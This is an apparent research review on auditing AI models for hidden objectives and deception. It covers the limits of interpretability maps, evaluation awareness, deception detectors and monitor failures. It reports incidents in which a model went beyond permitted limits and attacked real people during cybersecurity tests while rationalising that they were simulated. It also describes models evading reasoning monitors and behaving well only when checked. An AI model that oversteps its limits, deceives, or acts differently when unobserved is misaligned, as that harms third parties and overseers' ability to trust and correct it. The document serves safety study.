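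Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its internal tools, because researchers have more experience interpreting the written material. That is understandable, but in this case the written reasoning had misled people. Anthropic also tested the transcript on one of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, and the monitor wrongly accepted the model's argument that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's newer live monitors did catch the behaviour, so reading activations isn't the only way to detect it.

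### Warnings before release

In its system card for Mythos 5, the report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic had already written that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware that these actions were "transgressive" while it took them, which the actions alone could not establish. This makes simple ignorance a less likely explanation of what happened later, though the model could recognise that an action breaks the rules without knowing that a particular target is real.

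Even so, Anthropic says that its pre-release testing did not lead it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. Interpretability tools could not make up for the missing test, because researchers can only read the activations that a model produces on the inputs they give it. Even a complete list of the model's features would not have shown how those features would interact in a situation the researchers had not tried.

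### The UK AI Security Institute's analysis

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated another incident, in July 2026, in which Mythos 5 acted against real people during a cybersecurity test. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as it usually did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs.

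*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study at AISI, found a similar mismatch between the model's words and actions. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary so that it can keep working. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the person being attacked was real and had nothing to do with the test, then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it direct questions.

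After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it still attacked in every sample after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They tested seven models, and six of them frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm.

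The researchers also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models used about whether the person was real, all supporting the conclusion that the person was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the person was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. This pattern supports the researchers' hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which a model reasons toward the conclusion that its plan is acceptable instead of weighing the evidence properly. Finding the pattern did not require access to the models' activations.

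AISI and Anthropic therefore agree that Mythos 5 reasoned in a biased way, but some of their results look different. In Anthropic's test, one unambiguous line saying that a host was on the public internet stopped the model from continuing by its original route in every rerun, although in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. In AISI's test, 16 pieces of evidence made no difference to the attack rate. The tests involved different incidents, and Anthropic put its line in the latest output the model saw, while AISI put its evidence in a long summary. Another Anthropic experiment suggests that where the information appears could matter. A reminder of the permitted limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier.

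The two organisations also explain the better behaviour of newer models differently, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes. Anthropic gives more credit to improved training, and reported in its September assessment that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues think the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5 may come partly from the model recognising that its alignment is being tested. Both explanations could be true. Researchers could directly estimate how much each contributes by suppressing the model's representation of being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. If this made Opus 5.5 attack again and steering with random directions did not, AISI's explanation would look stronger.

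AISI also wants evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has said that its environment is simulated. Anthropic is more cautious about applying results from simulations to the real world, because a model that says this in a simulation is correct. AISI's position seems safer after these incidents, in which models said their environment was simulated and were wrong.

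### Motives and written reasoning

The investigators of these incidents had to work out both what the models did and why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns against inferring bad intent from a bad action alone. In one of its examples, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after receiving fake defamatory material about Anthropic. This looked like deception, but closer examination showed that the model had taken the material for an attempt to manipulate it, and it had learned in training to ignore such attempts.

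A model's written reasoning is often the first place to look for a motive, but it may become less reliable. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. OpenAI had seen no sign of the models hiding messages in unrelated text, and Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. It still concluded that the findings showed the importance of audits that go beyond written reasoning.

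### Reading what a model could say

Anthropic's global-workspace research offers one way to look inside a model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) compares language models with a theory of the human brain. According to the theory, most of the brain's processing is automatic, and people can report and deliberately reason about only a small part of it. The paper describes a similar division in language models.

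The tool behind this finding is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures an activation's effect on the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts, to identify concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it goes on to mention them. The researchers call this set of representations the J-space. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who work on global workspace theory, place the J-space in a band of the model's middle layers.

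Auditors could use the lens to find information that a model represents internally but leaves out of its written reasoning, such as the possibility that it is being tested. This use doesn't depend on whether the model is conscious. The lens also needs no dictionary of features, because it interprets activations through their effect on later words. But this design also limits it. If most of a model's processing never becomes available for the model to report, the cause of a bad decision may lie outside the J-space. An auditor who found nothing suspicious with the lens could therefore conclude only that the model did not seem ready to produce suspicious text.

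### Which tools produced the evidence

The work on persona features is the clearest contribution from a catalogue, but even there, the researchers used the dictionary as a list of candidates and labelled the important entries afterwards. The Sonnet 4.5 result came from steering aimed at a single question. The T-lens and NLAs, the main internal tools in Anthropic's incident assessment, are harder to classify. Researchers can apply them to many questions, as they could an atlas, but these tools interpret each activation on request and don't provide a fixed set of entries for two auditors to compare.

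The findings about persona features did not rely on circuit tracing, and Anthropic does not list it among its methods for the 2026 incidents. The OpenAI team thinks, though, that circuits may be needed to explain how the persona features interact with one another and with a model's inputs to produce its behaviour.

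## Why does finding a structure not settle what a model values?

When OpenAI's researchers added the toxic persona feature to GPT-4o, the model recommended crimes. This shows that the feature can change what the model does, but not that GPT-4o wants anyone to come to harm. An auditor has to take several more steps to get from a feature or circuit to a claim about values, and each step needs its own evidence.

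Consider two hypothetical models that answer honestly on every prompt in an audit. The sincere model has honesty as its aim. The wary model would lie when lying paid, but it expects someone to check its answers. Suppose a lie gains the wary model $g$, getting caught costs it $c$, and it puts the chance of a check at $p$. It then tells the truth whenever

$$p\,c > g$$

If $g$ is 1 and $c$ is 10, it is honest whenever it estimates the chance of a check to be above 10 per cent. Most audit prompts look like tests, so the two models could give identical answers throughout the audit.

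Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem generally. Let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be two hypotheses about a model's aims, and let $P_\theta(D)$ be the probability that an audit records the result $D$ if $\theta$ is true. If

$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D) \quad \text{for every possible } D$$

then no analysis of the results can tell the hypotheses apart. A model that can pick up any sign of being tested may behave well only when that sign is present, so passing the audit places it in a group of models that behave well under that audit. To show that such models exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model that complied perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation but behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. The argument covers behaviour alone, which is a good reason to look inside the model. But looking inside helps only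 if the auditor looks for something that differs between the two hypotheses.

### The steps from a map to a value

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does it separate the two models? |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents honesty | A feature or probe that works on new text and does better than on a randomised copy of the model | No |
| The representation is active now | Its activation on this prompt | No |
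| It causes the honest answer | Interventions on the original model, with controls | No |
| It guides choices across many situations | The same interventions on varied tasks, including ones where lying pays | Only if the wary model thinks that some of them are unchecked |
| Honesty is an aim and not a means | Removing whatever honesty would be useful for | Yes |
| People should accept this aim | A moral argument | Evidence about circuits cannot decide it |

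Atlases and attribution graphs mostly supply evidence for the first three claims, and a circuit explanation can be wrong even about those. A correct explanation can still fit both the sincere model and the wary model. Both represent honesty, and in both the representation may help produce the honest answer, because the wary model has to work out which answer is true in order to give it.

### Concepts, beliefs and desires

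The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which a list of concepts leaves out. A proposition is a claim that can be true or false, such as "someone will check this answer". An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it or supposing it. People explain one another's actions in these terms, and Chalmers thinks they will need to explain AI the same way. It matters a great deal whether a system believes that a war has started or has a war as its goal.

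A catalogue of active concepts does not settle what a model values. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even an auditor who knew which it was would not know whether the model believed it, wanted it or was considering it for the sake of argument. Two models with different values could both have active features for honesty, checking and the subject of a question, so a list of active features would look the same for each.

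Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term goal for the field. A thought log would record a system's important attitudes as they changed. For the two models it might contain these entries:

| Sincere model | Wary model |
|---|---|
| Judgement: someone will probably check this answer | Judgement: someone will probably check this answer |
| Goal: I tell the truth | Goal: nobody catches me lying |
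| | Goal: I tell the truth |

Even here, the goal of telling the truth appears in both columns. An auditor would also need to know that the wary model has this goal because of the two entries above it. Chalmers uses the term "reason logging" for extending the log to link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it.

No current method produces a log of a model's attitudes toward propositions, such as what it believes and what it wants. Researchers have trained probes to read simple propositions, such as whether a particular square on an Othello board has a black tile, but they could label the training data because they knew the true state of the board. Nobody has a similar record of a model's goals. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but they mainly find concepts, and it isn't clear how to tell from them which concepts the model has combined into a proposition or what attitude it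 takes toward that proposition. Some of their features may not even be concepts. For example, a feature that is active when a model flatters a user may reflect a habit, since a model can flatter people without having a concept of flattery. A model's written reasoning does express propositions and sometimes states a goal, but it can be false or omit the attitudes that matter.

Values pose a further difficulty because they can be inactive during an audit. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which a system has even when they are inactive. For example, people believe that Paris is the capital of France even while they are asleep. In a neural network, occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. The wary model's readiness to lie is dispositional, so nothing corresponding to it has to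 become active during an audit in which the model always expects a check.

Chalmers notes that most theories of mental content rely on what activates a state and what the state then causes. For desire, its effects matter more. Roughly, a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true. To find evidence of a desire, an auditor therefore has to see how the model's actions change when its beliefs change.

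### Why a cause is not yet a function

In neuroscience, researchers often damage a part of the brain and see which abilities are lost. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 used in early home computers. They had a full wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and an accurate simulation that could run three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games.

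Disabling some transistors stopped only one game. A transistor that stops only *Donkey Kong* does something simple, such as helping to add two numbers, and that game happens to need it when the others don't. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that the chip contained a "Donkey Kong transistor". The researcher would be right that the game fails without it, but the chip has no part devoted to the game, because it reads the game's instructions from memory.

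An "honesty circuit" could be misleading in the same way. The circuit might compare draft answers with information stored in the model and favour those that match. Both the sincere model and the wary model would need it to tell the truth, so ablating it would damage honest answers in both. The wary model could also use the comparison to check that its lies were false.

The comparison with the chip has limits. Engineers designed the chip to run any program, whereas training shapes a language model's parts around the behaviour it rewards, so some of those parts may be more specialised than a transistor. Interpretability researchers can also run better experiments than removing one part at a time. Jonas and Kording say that their results could have been more meaningful if they had been able to make the chip repeat a single operation. They also think the wiring diagram was useful, since they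 could not have simulated the chip without it, but it didn't explain how the chip organised its computations.

Research on editing facts in language models shows a related gap between locating a fact and knowing where to edit it. Causal tracing adds noise to the words for a subject, such as "the Space Needle", so that the model no longer completes the sentence with "Seattle". Researchers then restore the original activations a few layers at a time and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back. The layers that restore the most seem to carry the fact. It was natural to assume that these were also the best layers to edit to change the model's answer.

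In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing, a method for locating where a model stores a fact, shows where to edit that fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, reproduced correctly. Editing worked very well in the early and middle layers, even for facts that causal tracing had placed elsewhere. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8 per cent. In the layer usually edited, tracing results and editing success had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13).

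Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to resemble causal tracing more closely, for instance by erasing a fact instead of replacing it. The best version still explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation than the choice of layer did. They conclude that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, whereas editing shows where an intervention can override it. This distinction applies to frontier models too, but the numbers may not, because the experiments covered short factual sentences and models that are small by today's standards.

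This also applies to honesty. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) began with 16 attention heads that probes had linked to truthfulness, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model. A simple edit to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads often had no noticeable effect, which looked like strong evidence that the 16 heads were special. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit at each location. Editing the chosen heads this way worked about as well as fine-tuning for truthfulness without restricting the heads, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. Editing a single head was enough for five of the 24 they tried.

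An auditor who makes a model more honest by editing part of it has shown that the part can control honesty, but the model may normally produce honest answers in another way. Ablating the part, or replacing its activations with those from another prompt, gives better evidence of what it normally does, because a trained edit can introduce a signal that the model never uses on its own. A developer who wanted to repair the wary model would face the reverse problem, because the part that a map links to honesty may not be the best part to edit.

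### Telling an aim from a means

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example of a choice that doesn't reveal its purpose. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may prefer ice cream but choose vegetables for her health. An assistant that mistakes her means for her end can cause very bad outcomes in some environments, even if it has learned her choices correctly.

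One can test whether an agent values something only as a means by removing the reason for it and seeing whether the agent still pursues it. If Alice learned that ice cream was just as healthy, would she still choose vegetables? In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B this way. The model had to move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it picked up the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its unnecessary moves were towards the key.

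The fall from 100 to 17 per cent suggests that the key was mostly a means. The remaining 17 per cent is harder to interpret. The model might put some value on keys, but it seems more likely that the key distracted it because keys usually matter in puzzles. A habit can therefore persist after the reason for it is removed, and may look like an aim. Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to read the approximate positions of the model and the goal square, as the model represented them. These positions help to explain wrong moves by showing what the model took its situation to be, but the researchers did not have to discover the model's goal because they had told it what the goal was.

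For the two honest models, the equivalent of the door is the belief that someone will check. Their attribution graphs would have much in common. In both, some features would retrieve the relevant fact, others would compare it with possible answers, and others would favour the true one. Both models might also represent that they were in a test, since a sincere model can recognise a test too.

The difference would be that the wary model's belief about how likely it is to be checked must somehow affect whether it lies. A graph might show this effect, but it could easily miss it. The model might be honest by default and have an "unobserved" feature that makes it lie. That feature would be inactive on every audit prompt, and attribution graphs leave out inactive features. The belief might also work by changing attention patterns, which the original graphs hold fixed.

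An auditor should therefore change the belief on questions where a lie would pay:

| Model's belief | Sincere model | Wary model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will check | Tells the truth | Tells the truth |
| Nobody will check | Tells the truth | Lies |

In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more in some tests when researchers suppressed its representations of being tested. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing evaluation awareness in two other models did not make them show more self-preservation, which is some evidence that they had not been hiding it. Steering was not feasible on Claude Haiku 4.5, which showed signs of recognising the test in 42.6 per cent of cases and had a low self-preservation rate of 12.7 per cent. The paper notes that these results fit either genuine or strategic restraint.

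A negative result is convincing only if the intervention really changed the belief. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, show how hard this is to confirm. They trained an open Qwen model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, and not to mention the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to change what it believed, both by telling it in the system prompt and by steering:

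| How often the sign appeared (%) | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Exam questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5.0 | 99.7 |
| Told it was an evaluation | 94.3 | 99.9 |
| Told it was not an evaluation | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Steered towards evaluation | 40.8 | 99.9 |
| Steered towards deployment | 0.2 | 90.6 |

On exam questions, steering left the sign in place nine times out of ten. If the wary model stayed honest under steering this weak, the auditor might mistake it for the sincere one. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated worked much better here, but a model trying not to get caught has reason to doubt an auditor who says nobody is checking. The wording also matters, since telling the Qwen model that it was in deployment had far less effect than telling it that this was not an evaluation, perhaps because a model can be in deployment and under evaluation at once.

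Ideally the auditor would read the belief directly and confirm that it had changed. Donnelly and colleagues tested whether linear probes, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles could predict when the sign would appear. Across four sets of prompts, the best version of each had a median score of 0.66 for linear probes, 0.72 for the Jacobian lens and 0.63 for activation oracles, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None was reliable, even though this model mostly used obvious cues.

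A model might also detect the steering. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a concept to their activations. The best one detected 95.5 per cent of cases and raised no false alarms. After this training, steering affected the models more than before. But a wary model that detected an intervention could reasonably infer that someone was testing it, which is the belief the auditor was trying to remove.

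Suppose the intervention works and the model starts to lie. The auditor now knows that the model's honesty depended on expecting a check, but not why. The model might have been honest to avoid a penalty or to please whoever was reading. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20B with features related to sycophancy increased its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming did. To distinguish the two motives, a further experiment could keep the check but remove the penalty. The model would then lie if it had been avoiding the penalty, but stay honest if it was trying to please a reader it thought preferred honesty.

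### Who decides which examples are deceptive?

With a detector for deceptive intent, researchers wouldn't need a new experiment each time. To test the detector, they need examples that they already know to be deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that the field doesn't have enough of them. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome. Labelling an example as strategic deception therefore requires knowing what the model believed and wanted, which is what the detector was supposed to reveal.

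Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two often lets people predict the third. If a dog sees food and thinks that nobody is watching, observers can guess what it wants, so its actions show what it believes. With a language model, researchers usually see only the actions.

Labeling a model's false statement as dishonest can be a mistake for at least two reasons. First, the statement may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then runs out to play may have learned only that whining opens doors, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have no plan to mislead her. Second, the model may be playing a part. One benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene in which the agent snapped to attention and met the president's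 eyes. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, although an author isn't lying when they write a character who lies. When researchers asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher had.

Third, a prompt may change what the model believes. When given a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen and was hard to persuade otherwise. Labelling this a lie assumes that Gemini still believed it was Gemini.

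Smith and colleagues considered several ways round the problem. Researchers could detect known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, but they would still have to establish what the model believed. They could take labels from the model's written reasoning, which is sound for current models but misses any deception that the model doesn't write down. They could train a test model to deceive, but fine-tuning may only teach it a reflex. Or they could study agents at work, where a model's actions can contradict what it says, though real cases usually have more possible explanations. Smith and colleagues still think researchers can identify strategic deception in principle, by changing a model's circumstances and seeing whether its behaviour depends on what it believes about other people.

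The section sign in the Qwen experiment is an attempt to supply such labels for one belief, but it runs into a similar difficulty. The sign tended to appear on prompts where the original model had written that it was answering a test question, but not on those where it had suspected that someone was testing its intentions, as it sometimes did on harmful requests. The label therefore captures one way of recognising a test but largely misses the one that matters more for the wary model.

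The two honest models are a hard case for any detector trained on labelled answers. Neither has given a false answer, so all their answers would be labelled "honest". If the detector learned to recognise true statements, it would pass the wary model every time.

### If values are stable dispositions

A good reply is that a value may be nothing more than a stable tendency to choose in certain ways. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies a view called interpretationism to language models. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well, as it does for people but not for apples. Smith and colleagues take a similar view, and say that a model could have a belief without any single internal structure that represents it. If so, an auditor does not have to find a structure that represents honesty as an aim. A causal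 account that correctly predicted when the model would tell the truth would be an account of its values, or at least of the part that overseers need.

This reply is right on an important point. The sincere model and the wary model differ in a disposition that experiments can test, namely what they would do if they thought nobody was checking. Suppose researchers lowered a model's expectation of a check, confirmed that they had done so, and raised the reward for lying. If the model stayed honest across many kinds of task, it would be unreasonable to insist that it might "really" be the wary model. If the causal account also shows which factors the honest answers depend on, an auditor has a reason, beyond the behavioural results, to expect honesty in new situations where those factors are the same.

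Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* supports a similar point about misalignment. It allows that evidence from a model's internals could establish misalignment if what researchers read there also predicted what the model did. The same standard seems right for evidence of good values.

But the reply doesn't remove the need for the steps in the chain, because a disposition covers untested situations, and two accounts can agree on every test so far and disagree later. In a harmless example from Smith and colleagues, someone who says they left their keycard at home may believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the flat, and usually no one needs to know which. With the wary model, the detail matters because it determines what the model does when checks become rare or the gain from lying grows. With a gain of 1 and a penalty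 of 10, an audit that lowered the expected chance of a check from 90 to 20 per cent would find no lies.

The disposition also has to be stable. Models change what they appear to believe when a prompt gives them a new identity, and developers keep training them. An account of a model's choices as an assistant may not hold when the model plays a character, works for days as an agent or is updated. The auditor can claim to have verified a value only for the conditions that the experiments covered and any others that the causal account gives good reason to include.

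### Whether the value is a good one

Suppose the auditor has done everything possible and knows the sincere model will tell the truth in any situation. A man with a history of violence asks it where his former partner lives, and the model knows the address. A model that aims never to say anything false could refuse to answer, while one that aims to give people every truth they ask for would tell him. Both are honest in some sense, but most people would accept only the first.

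A map might show which of these aims a model has, and what it does when honesty conflicts with someone's safety. It might also correct a factual mistake in the moral argument, such as assuming the model had not understood the danger. But two people could agree on every feature, connection and prediction and still disagree about whether a model should ever withhold the truth, or mislead the man to protect his former partner. They could also disagree about the wary model, since one might accept it wherever checks are reliable, as employers accept staff who are honest because of auditors, while the other might want no such model in a hospital. More interpretability research would not settle either disagreement, because neither is about how the model works.

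## What may an auditor conclude when the map shows nothing wrong?

A clean map is evidence of safety only to the extent that the map would have looked different if something had been wrong. When an auditor finds nothing, the model may be fine, or the problem may lie somewhere the map doesn't cover. Finding a problem supports a firmer conclusion. If an auditor finds a feature for hiding information from users, and shows with ablation and fresh prompts that it makes the model mislead them, the model has a problem even if most of the map is wrong or missing.

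### A clean result in numbers

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, so the prior chance that a given model has one is 10 per cent. The map flags 60 per cent of the models with a hidden objective (its detection rate) and 5 per cent of the models without one (its false-alarm rate).

| | Hidden objective | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 855 | 895 |

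A flag raises the chance of a hidden objective to 60 in 105, or about 57 per cent. A clean result lowers it to 40 in 895, or about 4.5 per cent. If the map caught 95 per cent of real cases, a clean result would lower the chance to 5 in 860, or about 0.6 per cent.

In general, with detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, a clean result changes the odds like this:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

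When false alarms are rare, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1, so the fraction depends almost entirely on the share of real cases that the map misses. The prior matters too. If half of all models had hidden objectives, a model with a clean result from the 60 per cent map would still have about a 30 per cent chance of having one.

A flag isn't conclusive either, since 45 of the 105 flagged models are clean, but it gives the auditor something specific to test. After a clean result, the auditor can only search again with better tools or different prompts.

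### Why nobody knows the detection rate

To measure the detection rate directly, researchers would need many models known to have acquired hidden objectives in ordinary training, and nobody has such a collection. Researchers usually plant objectives in models instead, but AuditBench showed that the measured rate depends heavily on how they do so.

Sample size is also a problem, even if planted objectives are realistic. A map that detects 86 per cent of hidden objectives would still get a perfect score on 20 test models about one time in 20. For a clean result to lower an auditor's estimate of the chance of a hidden objective from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, with the false-alarm rate above, the map would have to catch about 99.1 per cent of real cases. Showing this with similar confidence would take about 350 test models without a single miss, and AuditBench has 56.

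An auditor cannot tell from FVU (the share of variation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct) whether the dictionary would capture a hidden objective, even though FVU is easier to measure. Suppose the objective affects very few tokens, and so accounts for only 0.001 per cent of the variation in a model's activations. A dictionary could omit it and its FVU would rise by only 0.00001. A dictionary with a high FVU could still capture the objective if it happened to contain the right feature.

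The share of labelled neurons has the same weakness. It counts every neuron equally, and most labels describe what a neuron does on common text. In a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, the podcaster Robert Wiblin asked whether the deception could be in the 10 per cent of a model that researchers don't understand, or in the last 1 per cent. An auditor can't determine that from FVU or a count of labels.

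### What a map can miss

Every dictionary leaves part of the activations unexplained, usually more on unusual text such as the scrambled request for password-stealing software. An objective that operated only on such text might not appear in a list of features. Auditors should therefore report the unexplained share for the audit prompts themselves, and treat any prompt with a very large share as unsearched. An atlas built from a reference panel can also miss a problem that all the panel models have, because anything they share counts as normal.

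A behaviour can also depend on many weak units. Suppose a reviewer compares two versions of a model and examines only the features whose contribution to some decision has changed by at least 0.05. If 400 features have each changed by 0.005 in the same direction, the reviewer examines none of them, even though their total change of 2 could reverse the decision. Goodfire's sparsity test doesn't rule this out, because it measured average performance on ordinary text.

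An audit can also miss a behaviour because its prompts don't contain the trigger. If one conversation in 100,000 sets off the behaviour, an auditor who runs 10,000 typical conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. In ten million real conversations, the behaviour would occur about 100 times.

More prompts don't help if the trigger is the absence of a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked for this problem in its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Forty-three per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little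 about which way this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that, a reader can't tell how far to discount the good behaviour in those transcripts.

Even a simple search can miss relevant data. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan had missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first stage had picked out for signs of internet access. This wider search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding the known incidents again was a small test of the detection rate, and it makes the absence of further cases more convincing.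 Auditors who search activations rather than text could run the same kind of test.

Maps also go out of date. If a developer labels an atlas in March and trains the model further in June, some features may have changed their function and new ones may have no entry. Researchers can check whether the old dictionary still reconstructs the new activations well, and replace the map if it doesn't. But good reconstruction doesn't rule out a small new objective, for the same reason that FVU can't stand in for the detection rate. Auditors would need to repeat the tests with planted problems on the new version before relying on the old map.

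A clean map is especially hard to interpret after further training meant to remove a problem, because the training may have only hidden it. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda discussed an experiment that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seems to have drowned out the old fact without deleting it. After such an edit, a model told "I love the Eiffel Tower" and then asked where Barack Obama was born could answer "Rome". Nanda thinks that much of what researchers call unlearning is this kind of suppression, which someone with full control of the model can undo fairly easily. Training a model against an internal detector can also make the detector less reliable, because the model may learn to avoid the detector without giving up the behaviour.

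### Nanda's case for several defences

Similar difficulties led Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, to reject his earlier view that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. That view is appealing because a deceptive model can say whatever its overseers want to hear, while faking its internal computations seems much harder. Nanda agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but thinks that people who stress those flaws often hold interpretability to a lower standard. Superposition and the errors in the best tools already prevent great confidence, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. To rule out a deception circuit, researchers would have to know that they hadn't missed it, and it isn't clear whether understanding 99 per cent of the model, or even 99.99 per cent, would be enough.

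Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. He doubts that current approaches, internal or behavioural, will achieve this for superintelligent systems. He still thinks interpretability is worth having as one of several defences, especially for the powerful systems that come before superintelligence. He told Wiblin that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful.

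Suppose the auditor in the earlier example also uses a behavioural test that, like the map, catches 60 per cent of real cases and flags 5 per cent of clean models. A model that passes both has about a 1.9 per cent chance of having a hidden objective if the two methods make their mistakes independently, but the chance stays at 4.5 per cent if they make exactly the same mistakes. Nanda hopes that interpretability will make different errors from behavioural methods, and to some extent it probably does. But a model that recognises an audit could defeat both by behaving well and never activating the features the auditor is looking for.

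The discussion under Nanda's post includes a proposal for avoiding the problem of the missing 1 per cent. If researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest. One reply was that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it addressed. Another was that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can carry unexplained information in the exact strengths of its features. The proposal is right in principle, but current replacement models are a long way from supporting it.

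A different comment is more favourable to internal methods. Companies put far more effort into making a product's answers seem friendly than researchers put into their test models. The answers may therefore reveal less in a real audit than in an auditing game, while the activations may remain more informative. If so, black-box tools may do worse on commercial models than their strong AuditBench results suggest.

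Nanda is not very confident in his forecast, and he makes an exception for a future in which large numbers of AI researchers could, for example, inspect every feature in detail. Goodfire's use of AI agents to experiment on neurons is an early version of this. Work on that scale would make maps more complete, but auditors would still need some way to measure what the maps miss.

### From explanations to proofs

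A proof would remove the need for a detection rate, because it covers every input in a stated range, including untested ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to turn circuit explanations into proofs. They trained very small transformers from 151 random seeds to output the largest of a few numbers, then tested 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on a model's accuracy.

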